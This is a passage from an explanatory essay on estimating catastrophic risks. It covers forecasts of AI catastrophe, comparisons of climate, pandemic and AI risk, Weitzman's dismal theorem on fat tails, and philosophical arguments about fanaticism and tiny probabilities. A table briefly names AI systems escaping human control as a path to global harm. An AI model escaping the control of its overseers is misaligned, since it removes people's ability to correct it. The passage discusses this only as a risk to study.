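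In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle and are happy to add the balance between rival systems as a fifth story. If that story had a 20% chance of success, it would lower the estimate from 6.25% to 5%. They doubt that the list misses much else. Dung's bounds also hold only if the individual estimates are sound. Someone who is overconfident about alignment will get an "upper bound" that is too low.

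The figure also depends on what counts as destruction. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They exclude a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people free in their private lives, which Sienicki and Sienicki could count as permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability, and insist that each step from a local failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence.

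The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's panel about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 1% chance by 2050 and a 2% chance by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then, the figures are 5% and 10%. Much of the disagreement about AI's danger may therefore be about how fast it will progress, which people can observe well before 2100.

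### Imagining what could go wrong

Both methods can cover only disasters that someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central difficulty with AI. Climate scientists know which quantities to measure, such as temperature and sea level, and drug regulators know what liver damage looks like, but the list of possible harms from AI is incomplete.

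They propose that teams of writers produce detailed scenarios of catastrophe and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results and repeat the process, with each round adding some events that had not been imagined before. Suppose that the AI accidents seen so far cost $1 billion once a decade, or $0.1 billion a year on average. If the writers describe a $1 trillion disaster and the underwriters give it a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss rises to $1.1 billion a year, most of which an analyst who used only past accidents would have missed.

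The precedent is American terrorism insurance, under which the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One recent scenario was a radioactive bomb in Atlanta. In the request that Carpenter and colleagues quote, the government asks only what the attack would cost, not how likely it is. Underwriters normally estimate likelihood from past claims, and here there are none. The proposal would probably improve the list of scenarios more than the probabilities.

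AI companies already have to decide which risks are catastrophic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the term for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI identifies "systemic" risks by non-numerical criteria, including how large and fast the harm would be, whether it would cascade, and how hard it would be to reverse. Speed is also part of Posner's definition of a catastrophe, and irreversibility is part of Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe.

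In practice, companies mostly begin with a fixed list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and test whether a model has the relevant capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A good policy would state the largest probability of a given harm that the company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on this, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, the gap that Carpenter and colleagues want to fill.

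### Why a single ranking misleads

| | Climate change | Engineered pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the probabilities | Physical models and temperature records for warming; little for social collapse | Records of natural outbreaks; expert judgement for engineered ones | Arguments, scenarios and expert judgement |
| Worst outcome | Collapse of civilisation; extinction seems hard to reach through heat alone | Collapse or extinction, though most forecasts concern far smaller epidemics | Extinction or permanent loss of human control |
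| Path to global harm | Warming is already global; collapse would need famine, war or other failures to spread | Contagion | Powerful systems escape control, people misuse them, or institutions come to depend on them |
| What would change the estimate | Research on how societies respond to warming; new emissions trends | Trials of what AI lets novices do; screening of DNA orders | The speed of AI progress; success or failure of safety methods |

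The available probabilities for climate change, engineered pandemics and AI describe different events, so they are a poor basis for ranking the three risks. A 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic adds up to about 20% over 75 years, twice the 10% that the median expert gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100 after rapid progress. But the epidemic figure covers any event that kills at least 100,000 people, while the AI figure covers only events that kill more than 800 million.

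The categories also overlap. If AI helps someone to start a pandemic, the deaths count under both AI and pandemics. In the 2026 survey, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others considered the dangers that do not involve AI to be substantial. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same disasters and still attribute very different shares of the risk to AI.

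Ranking risks by cause understates climate change the most, because much of its effect may come through other threats. Suppose that a global pandemic has a 1% chance of ending in extinction, and that a much hotter world, with less food in reserve, raises this to 2%. Warming would double the extinction risk from a pandemic, but the ranking would attribute the full 2% to pandemics.

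## Do extreme outcomes break cost-benefit analysis?

Many of the probabilities above are for disasters of at least a certain size, such as an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Cost-benefit analysis compares policies by their expected costs and benefits, so it also depends on how much worse a disaster could be. For most hazards, the worst cases are so improbable that they barely affect the result, but for some they can account for most of the expected loss or make it impossible to calculate.

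### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. Human height has a thin tail, so extreme values quickly become rare enough to ignore. Earthquakes have a fat tail, which means that extreme ones are too likely to ignore. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, if earthquakes varied as heights do, the 2011 earthquake in Japan would have been as extreme as a woman 20 feet tall.

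Suppose that every disaster of some kind costs at least one life, and that the chance of losing more than x lives is

P(X > x) = x^(−a), for x above 1.

The smaller a is, the fatter the tail. The chance of losing more than 100 lives is 1 in 10,000 if a is 2, 1 in 100 if a is 1, and 1 in 10 if a is 0.5.

Suppose an analyst counts any loss above some cap M as a loss of M. The average capped loss is 1 plus the area under the curve x^(−a) between 1 and M. A cap of a million might suit someone who counts only deaths in a single country, while a cap of a trillion makes sense only for someone who also counts people who would never be born.

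| a | Average capped loss | M = 10⁶ | M = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 − 1/M | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 + ln M | 14.8 | 28.6 |
| 0.5 | 2√M − 1 | 1,999 | 1,999,999 |

When a is 2, the cap makes no practical difference. When a is 1, raising the cap a millionfold roughly doubles the average. When a is 0.5, the same increase multiplies the average by 1,000, so the result depends heavily on the chosen cap. Without a cap, the average is infinite when a is 1 or 0.5.

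The result also depends on how badness grows with the size of the loss. If badness is the square of the number of lives lost, the average for a = 2 becomes 1 + 2 ln M, which is 28.6 with the lower cap and 56.3 with the higher one. The tail therefore has a large effect on the average, whereas it had little effect when every life counted equally.

Data often cannot show which kind of tail a hazard has. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) fits two curves to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of more than 3 °C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5 °C. But the chance of more than 10 °C is less than one in a million on the thin-tailed curve and 1.4% on the fat-tailed curve, about 20,000 times as high.

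In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the climate economist William Nordhaus distinguishes two ways in which extreme outcomes can matter to a cost-benefit analysis. Under "weak tail dominance", they strongly affect the result, but it settles as the analyst includes rarer and rarer events. Under "strong tail dominance", it never settles. Weak dominance may be common. *Why Extremely Unlikely Climate Events Matter* (Quiggin, 2018) attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less.

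### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that strong tail dominance can arise whenever people have to learn about a potentially unlimited catastrophe from limited data. He called this the "dismal theorem".

Let average consumption today be 1, and let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after any damage from climate change. It is easier to work with Y = ln C. If Y is 0, consumption has not changed, and if Y is −4.6, it has fallen to 1% of today's level. Weitzman uses a standard family of utility functions, one of which is

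U(C) = −1/C.

With this function, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Halving consumption from 1 to 0.5 lowers utility by one unit, while halving it from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers it by 100. The marginal utility of consumption is 1/C², which equals e^(−2Y).

How much should people give up today to guarantee one extra (very small) unit of consumption in the future? If β is the weight they give to future utility, the most they should pay per unit is

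price = β × the expected value of e^(−2Y).

Suppose first that Y follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a known standard deviation s. The price is then β × e^(2s²), which is always finite but extremely sensitive to s. It is about 7β if s is 1, 3,000β if s is 2, and 66 million β if s is 3.

In reality, people don't know the spread and must estimate it. Weitzman starts from a prior, the probabilities held before seeing the data, in which the probability of a spread s is proportional to s^(−k). This form favours no particular unit of measurement. People then make n observations of Y. When s is very large, the probability of each observation is roughly proportional to 1/s, because the bell curve is stretched over a wider range. The n observations therefore multiply the prior by about s^(−n), which makes the updated probability of a large spread roughly proportional to s^(−(n+k)).

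Averaging the bell curves over all these possible spreads gives a curve called Student's t. Its tail falls like |y|^(−(n+k)), so it is fat even though each bell curve has a thin tail.

To find the price, one multiplies this probability by the value of extra consumption and adds up the results:

e^(2|y|) × |y|^(−(n+k)), for ever more negative y.

An exponential eventually outgrows any power. If n + k is 10, the product starts to rise once |y| passes 5, when consumption is 0.7% of today's. If n + k is 50, the rise starts at |y| = 25, when consumption is about one seventy-billionth of today's. More data moves the start of the rise to a larger |y| but cannot prevent it, so the price is infinite.

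Nobody could live on a seventy-billionth of today's consumption, so Weitzman adds a floor, a level of consumption at which people die. He links it to λ, a version of the value of a statistical life measured in multiples of yearly consumption. With the utility function above, the floor is 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 100, roughly the usual figure for one person, people die when consumption falls to about 1% of today's. The floor makes the price finite, but Weitzman proves that, for any fixed amount of data, the price grows without limit as λ grows. Enough data would bring the price close to its true value for any given λ, but no finite amount would do so for every λ at once.

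The theorem concerns the value of a small, *guaranteed* addition to future consumption, and cutting emissions does not guarantee one. It does not show that a climate catastrophe is likely, or that society should spend everything it has to avoid one. Weitzman concluded, more modestly, that analysts who leave out the tail should have to justify doing so, and that uncertainty about the tail favours larger emissions cuts, though he did not know how much larger. He also thought that the treatment of catastrophes could matter more than the discount rate, which climate economists had been arguing about.

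### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's replies

Nordhaus had begun his critique in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), which concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. One condition is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Society should then pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance that it would destroy everything were only 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies, however, accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be very expensive.

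The theorem also requires a fat enough tail. If the chance that consumption falls below a share c of today's level is c^a, the price in the example above is finite only when a is greater than 2. Nordhaus estimated a from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and from a second set of consumption disasters. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, so he concluded that the tail is too thin for the theorem to apply. This is weak evidence about a global catastrophe. The lowest estimates are barely above 2 and have wide margins of error, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A collapsing country can also receive aid from other countries and trade with them, which the whole world cannot do.

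Nordhaus also points out that the theorem includes no policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would make the expected loss enormous without affecting what anyone should do. The same mathematics could apply to many hazards, including asteroids and enslavement by robots. If preventing each of them had infinite value, cost-benefit analysis could not divide a budget among them.

Weitzman had anticipated the point about other hazards. He replied that each may deserve its own analysis, but that this is no reason to ignore the tail of climate change, which he considered more worrying because people know less about it. He put the chance of a climate cataclysm within two centuries at thousands of times that of a very large asteroid impact. This ranking makes sense only if the losses are finite, because with infinite losses even a probability thousands of times smaller would give an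 infinite expected loss.

Weitzman's main reply was to stop defending the infinite result, and by 2011 he was calling infinity "a side show". In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he accepted that nobody would pay an infinite amount, and that an analyst can easily make the result finite by changing the utility function or cutting off the distribution. But the finite answer may depend on details of the cut-off that nobody can justify. He also noted that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the kind of utility function Nordhaus was criticising.

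He added that the possibility of a thin tail doesn't offset the possibility of a fat one. Someone who thinks his two curves for climate sensitivity are equally likely to be right should put the chance of a value above 10 °C at about 0.7%, which is half the fat-tailed figure and 10,000 times the thin-tailed one.

Some critics, including Nordhaus, answered that people could learn how bad the problem is and change course. Weitzman doubted they could do so in time. Even if emissions stopped completely, about 70% of the peak excess carbon dioxide would remain in the air after a century and about 40% after a thousand years.

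### Which assumptions carry the result?

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), the economist Antony Millner tested the objections one by one. Some critics had argued that an infinite price for the first small unit of guaranteed consumption is harmless. If people could safely set aside a tenth of today's consumption, future consumption could never fall below 0.1, and an extra unit would never be worth more than 100. Millner replies that no climate policy can guarantee such a minimum. Policies only change the odds, so the price can again be infinite.

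He shows when this happens. Suppose that at high temperatures T, the probability density falls like T^(−g) and consumption falls like T^(−γ), and let η be the degree of risk aversion, which is 2 for U = −1/C. Expected utility is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

If g = 2, as in a simple model of climate sensitivity, and γ = 2, as in Nordhaus's model, η must be below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage estimate, η must be below 1.15. Economists commonly set η at 2, which is above both limits.

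Millner is less sure about the fat tail itself. Weitzman's prior already has a fat tail. Millner mentions another standard prior, under which large spreads become exponentially less likely, and expects it to give a thin tail. In the bell-curve example, however, the price would still be infinite under this prior, because e^(2s²) grows faster than any exponential in s declines.

Physics may also limit the tail. In a simple model that Millner describes, a more sensitive climate takes longer to warm, which caps the warming possible by any given date. But the harm could be unlimited even if the warming is not. The usual damage functions leave people with something to consume even at temperatures high enough to boil their blood. If consumption would in fact fall to zero at some attainable temperature, the expected loss is again infinite, even without a fat tail.

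The result therefore depends on the assumption that utility has no lower limit. Replacing −1/C with −1/(ν + C), where ν is a positive number, makes the worst possible utility −1/ν. Millner uses a similar function and finds that the price varies by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes above 1. He regards values above 1 as reasonable but stresses that the choice still has to be justified. Choosing ν amounts to deciding how bad a catastrophe would be.

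Millner goes further and argues that any lower limit on utility, however low, removes the problem for choices between policies. He relies on a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky, which implies that if utility is bounded and one policy is better than another, changes to sufficiently improbable outcomes will not reverse the ranking. But what counts as "sufficiently improbable" depends on the limit. If the worst outcome is bad enough, a one-in-a-million chance of it may still determine which policy ranks higher.

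Limits on each person's utility may not limit society's loss either. If society adds up everyone's utility, a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total. But if there were almost nothing to consume, almost nobody would be alive. Weitzman's formula uses the average survivor's utility, however few people survive. Millner finds that if society counts total welfare instead, the falling population can keep the loss finite.

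The philosopher John Broome argues more directly for a limit in *A Small Chance of Disaster* (2013). Because humans are a finite species on a finite planet, he says, there must be a limit to how bad anything that happens here can be. He also questions whether an unlikely climate catastrophe would outweigh the likely harm from climate change. According to World Health Organization reports he cites, climate change is likely to kill tens of millions of people, and a one in a hundred chance of billions of deaths also comes to tens of millions of expected deaths.

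That comparison leaves out people who would never be born. Broome estimates conservatively that extinction within the next few thousand years would prevent tens of trillions of lives. If each life prevented counts as a loss, a one in a hundred chance of extinction means an expected loss of at least 100 billion lives, over a thousand times the number of likely deaths. If, as many people think, adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad, the loss is far smaller. Broome is right that the loss has a limit, but that limit could be in the billions or the trillions, depending on which view of population ethics is correct.

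### Where to cut off the tail

A finite limit can still leave the answer very uncertain. Take Weitzman's utility function with its floor, and suppose that a catastrophe that would kill everyone has a probability q. The largest share of consumption worth giving up to remove the danger is

qλ / (1 + qλ).

For a probability of 0.5%, the results are as follows.

| λ, in multiples of yearly consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
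|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman gives the 83% figure himself. This example has only one catastrophe with a known probability, and no infinity or fat tail, yet the answer ranges from a modest tax to nearly everything people have. But a λ as high as 1,000 implies that losing 83% of consumption lowers utility by only 0.5%, which few people would believe about their own lives. Checks like this can rule out some cut-offs but are unlikely to leave only one.

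In *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, the economist Ross McKitrick tried to make the theorem less alarming, but his results also depend on the assumed worst case. He assumes that future consumption is equally likely to be anywhere between some worst case and 50% above today's level. If the worst case is a 25% loss, a guaranteed unit of future consumption is worth 0.9% of a unit today. If it is a 95% loss, the guaranteed unit is worth 13.3%, which McKitrick does not consider unduly large. But extending his formula to a 99% loss gives 67%, and nobody has data that could distinguish a worst case of 95% from one of 99%.

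Sometimes the cut-off is hidden in another part of the model. Weitzman calculates that a standard damage function reduces output by only 19% at 10 °C of warming. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, people would be 44 times as rich as today, instead of 55 times without the warming. With this function, an analyst could use a very fat-tailed temperature distribution and still find that extreme warming hardly matters.

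Analysts can detect the problem by moving the cut-off and repeating the calculation. Nordhaus imagines officials deciding how close to a fault line people may build. Planning for the worst earthquake in a century might require a distance of 100 metres. The officials can then consider the worst earthquake in a thousand years, ten thousand years, and so on. If the required distance stays close to 100 metres, they can ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the decision depends on how much of the tail they include.

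Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about practice than their dispute suggests. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, finds no universal rule for when to apply cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman wanted economists to keep using it but to publish results for many assumptions about extreme outcomes. For the 0.5% catastrophe, that would mean giving a government the whole range from 5% to 98%, with the value of λ used for each figure.

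## Should a tiny chance of an enormous outcome decide what we do?

Weitzman's infinite price came from a fat tail, but expected value can also become infinite in a simple coin game. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 units if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

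½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no limit. Anyone who maximises expected value should therefore pay any finite price to play, although the chance of winning more than 1,000 units is only 1 in 512. If the prizes were money, one could answer that a second billion dollars matters less than the first. The modern version avoids this answer by paying in units of utility. A limit on the prizes does solve the problem. If nobody can win more than about a million units (2²⁰), the game is worth only 21.

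Bostrom described a related problem in 2009 and called it "Pascal's mugging". Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, imagines a shifty man who asks a passer-by for her pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. If she gives the spell a one in a trillion chance of working, paying him saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If she thinks the chance is a million times smaller, he can promise to save a million times as many people. She can reply that bigger promises are less believable, but this reply works only if her confidence falls at least as fast as his promises grow.

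The view that she should pay, if the promise is big enough, is a case of fanaticism. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it precisely. For every probability ε above zero and every finite value v, there is a finite value V such that

a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily good, expected value theory implies fanaticism, the view that any certain good is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough good. A probability ε of an outcome worth V has a higher expected value than a certain outcome worth v whenever V is greater than v/ε. If v is a billion lives saved and ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, V has to be more than 10¹⁰⁹ lives. On the matching view about harms, which Nordhaus's asteroid example illustrates, any sure loss is better than a tiny chance of a large enough loss.

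### The devil's 50,000 trades

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and immediate death otherwise. He then keeps offering swaps, and each one multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning by 0.1 per cent.

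| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10^10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 in 10^22 |

Someone who accepts every trade gives up a guaranteed year of life and almost certainly dies that night, even though each trade looks attractive and multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99.

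Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- *Recklessness*, their name for fanaticism. Some tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than any sure gain.
- *Timidity*. For some prize, a slight cut in the chance of winning is so important that no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for it. This remains true however strictly one defines "slight".
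- *Non-transitivity*. Some gamble A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a ranking is not timid, a big enough increase in the prize can outweigh any slight cut in the chance of winning. A finite series of slight cuts leads from certainty down to any probability above zero, and if the prize grows enough at each step, each gamble is better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble, a tiny chance of an enormous prize, is better than the certain prize at the start, so the ranking is reckless.

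Giving up transitivity would let someone approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But that person would be in the same position as the commuter who kept paying to swap the train, the bus and the car. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to consider doing so more seriously. Most of the debate is about whether to be reckless or timid.

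### Arguments for fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts that fanaticism is counterintuitive but doubts that people have reliable intuitions about small probabilities. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the case against fanaticism but don't support fanaticism, because people who misjudge small chances may give them too much weight or too little.

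His positive arguments do not assume expected value theory. One relies on scale independence, the idea that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same number should not change which option is better. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that for some probability, say one in a billion, no prize is better than saving a thousand lives for certain. By scale independence, no prize at that probability is better than saving one life for certain, or even than curing one headache. At higher probabilities, large enough prizes do beat sure gains, so there must be a threshold somewhere in between. Just above it, a big enough prize is better than saving a million lives for certain, while just below it, no prize is better than curing one headache. Anyone who rejects fanaticism therefore has to give up scale independence or accept that a tiny difference in probability can matter this much.

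Another argument starts from *separability*, the principle that events nobody can influence should not affect a choice. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains it with a distant planet. In the small example below, someone on Earth can create one happy life for certain or take a 20% chance of creating six. The number of happy lives on the distant planet is uncertain, and nothing done on Earth can change it.

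| Probability | 20% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Safe option plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Risky option plus planet | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The two totals are equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5, with a 16% chance of each. But the safe total has a 20% chance of being 1 and a 16% chance of being 6, while the risky total has those chances reversed. The risky total is therefore better by *stochastic dominance*, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. If the planet should not affect the choice, the risky option must also be better without it. With more columns, the same argument shows that a one in a million chance of creating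 1,000,001 happy lives is better than creating one for certain.

The most persuasive argument may be the rescue case in Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism*. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four people on a large one. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island but has only a one in three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose first that nobody knows who is where, and that all five people are equally likely to be the one on the small island. If the boat heads for the small island, each person has a 3 in 15 chance of survival. If it heads for the large island, each has a 4 in 15 chance (⅓ × ⅘). Heading for the large island therefore gives everyone a better chance. It should not matter which people are on which island, so the large island is also the better choice when the captain knows who is where.

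In general, if the small island has n people and the large one has m, and the boat has a probability p of reaching the large one, heading there gives everyone a better chance of survival whenever pm is greater than n. This holds however small p is. Even people who ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives would prefer a higher chance of survival to a lower one, so they cannot easily reject the argument. However, the argument covers only rescues, and it concerns which outcome is better, not what the captain has a duty to do.

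### Conflicts within fanaticism

Separability in its general form contradicts stochastic dominance, which weakens the separability argument (Russell 2021, *On two arguments for Fanaticism*). For example, one St Petersburg game might create 2, 4, 8, … happy lives, and a worse game one fewer in each case (1, 3, 7, …). Separability implies that playing the better game both on Earth and on a distant planet is better than playing the worse game in both places.

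But we can link the games so that the totals are the same. We toss a dime until it lands heads and use the result for both copies of the better game. For the worse games, we also toss a penny. If it lands heads, the game on Earth creates one life, and the game on the planet creates twice as many lives as one copy of the better game, minus one. If it lands tails, Earth and the planet swap outcomes.

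| Tosses of the dime | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better game on Earth and on the planet | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 8 = 16 | … |
| Worse games, if the penny lands heads | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 + 15 = 16 | … |
| Worse games, if the penny lands tails | 3 + 1 = 4 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 15 + 1 = 16 | … |

Each worse game still has a one in two chance of creating one life, a one in four chance of creating three, and so on. Yet the better pair and the worse pair always create the same number of lives.

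A defender of fanaticism can restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is all the argument needs. Russell replies that whatever makes the restricted principle plausible seems to support the general one too. A fanatic also can't easily dismiss gambles with infinitely many outcomes as unrealistic, because fanaticism requires ever larger prizes for ever smaller chances, and Beckstead and Thomas show that such prizes can be used to build a version of the St Petersburg gamble.

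A fanatic values a gamble such as the St Petersburg game more than any prize it could pay. Kosonen describes how others could exploit this. Suppose a woman owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays one unit more than the usual version. Once the game is over, she will have a finite prize and will pay $100 to exchange it for a ticket to the usual game. She can foresee this before the game starts, and she knows her current ticket is better than the usual one. So she pays $50 now to prevent the exchange, even though she could keep her ticket for free by refusing every offer.

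Infinite prizes raise a further problem. If some tiny chance of a large finite prize beats any sure gain, the same chance of an infinite prize must too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They could use their resources to build a utopia of finite value or to keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue until they were completely certain it would fail.

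### Limiting utility

The most common alternative is to put a limit on utility, as Millner did to keep the price of climate insurance finite. Suppose the utility of x years of happy life is

u(x) = x / (x + 1,000),

which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Someone with this utility function accepts the devil's first six trades, which give a 99.4% chance of a million years. The seventh would raise the utility of the prize by only 0.09% while cutting the chance of winning by 0.1%, so they refuse it.

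The drawback is that improvements hardly matter once an outcome is close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the first gives 10^10 years of happy life and the second gives 10^80. If it lands tails, the first brings an hour of misery and the second brings an hour and one second. If 10^10 years is close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years of happiness, so the first gamble is better.

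Limited utility can also favour long shots. In another of their cases, historians in a utopia have good records of a happy past but cannot quite rule out that someone faked them. Suppose we apply the formula above to the total number of good lives in the world's history, which is a million if the records are true and a thousand if they are fake. If there is a 1% chance that the records are fake, one extra good life in that case is worth more than 2,000 extra good lives in the much more likely case that the records are true.

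Russell notes that separate limits on nearby and distant value would stop distant events from affecting choices at home. But beyond some point, no amount of good in one place could then make up for a large loss in another.

Moral uncertainty can lead back to fanaticism. Suppose someone thinks utility probably has a limit but gives some credence to a theory on which it does not. If she handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and respects any preference that all her theories share, her overall utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions. If one of those functions is unlimited, so is the sum, however small that function's weight. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that her preferences would be reckless, though they accept that this could be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

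### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, which is the same idea as regulators' de minimis rules. The philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas J. J. Smith (not the Martin Smith of the normalcy account) have recently defended versions of it. Monton wants to avoid fanaticism. Smith is more concerned with the St Petersburg gamble, and says only that people *may* ignore small probabilities.

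The simplest rule is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below a threshold. But if a lottery has a million tickets, each with a different prize, and the threshold is 1 in 100,000, following the rule means ignoring every possible result. Which outcomes fall below the threshold also depends on how finely someone describes them. "Ten happy years" could be one likely outcome or a huge number of unlikely ones, since the years could go in many slightly different ways.

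Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider *tail discounting*, which ignores only the best and worst outcomes of each gamble, up to a small total probability, except to break ties. This solves both problems but still needs a threshold, which creates the extreme sensitivity that Wilkinson warned about. A gamble that could create 10^80 lives, with a probability just below the threshold, is no better than one that could create a single life, with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a per cent.

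Small risks can also add up, as with the regulator's hundred chemicals. Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson made this a general argument against de minimis rules in 2020. A society that ignores any risk of catastrophe below one in a million might, over the years, take ten million independent risks of one in two million each. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be more than 99%. The society could instead apply the threshold to groups of risks, but whether it ignored a risk would then depend on how officials had grouped it.

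Kaczmarek thinks people who follow these rules ignore the wrong possibilities. He compares the mugger with a warlord who, in return for someone's pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, most people would accept the warlord's and refuse the mugger's. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits what people know about the world, whereas the mugger's magic does not. Kaczmarek proposes that people may ignore outcomes that are possible only on theories they hardly believe.

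He cannot leave probability out altogether. Suppose an inventor's device would destroy the world if one of two equally likely theories of gravity is true, and would do nothing if the other is. The disaster is outlandish according to the second theory, but it would be wrong to ignore a 50% chance of it. His proposal explains the reaction to muggers well, but it is less safe as a rule for new technologies, because someone relying on the physics of Kelvin's day could have dismissed a nuclear explosion as magic.

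### Permissivism

The responses so far try to show that the sure gain is better. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that this is also a mistake. He distinguishes *anti-fanaticism*, the view that rational people must sometimes prefer a sure gain to a tiny chance of any prize, from *permissivism*, the view that neither preference is required.

His argument against anti-fanaticism extends it from tiny probabilities to tiny *changes* in probability. On this broader version, a large enough sure improvement is better than any sufficiently small shift of probability from a bad outcome to a good one. Let one point stand for such an improvement, and suppose there are three equally likely states of the world:

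| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the first trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After the second trade | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After the third trade | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds one point in every state and then takes four points away in one of them, a different one each time. After three trades, the person has three points for certain instead of four. With only three states, nobody has to accept these trades, since a one in three chance of a loss is not tiny. But with a million states and a loss of 1,000,001 points, each trade carries a one in a million chance of a loss and otherwise brings a gain, so the anti-fanatic must accept it. After a million trades, someone who started with 1,000,001 points for certain has 1,000,000 for certain, which is worse, even though each trade was supposed to be an improvement.

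Anyone who follows limited utility or tail discounting avoids this circle by refusing some of the trades. Refusing them means sometimes favouring a tiny shift in probability over a sure improvement, which is what the anti-fanatic wanted to rule out.

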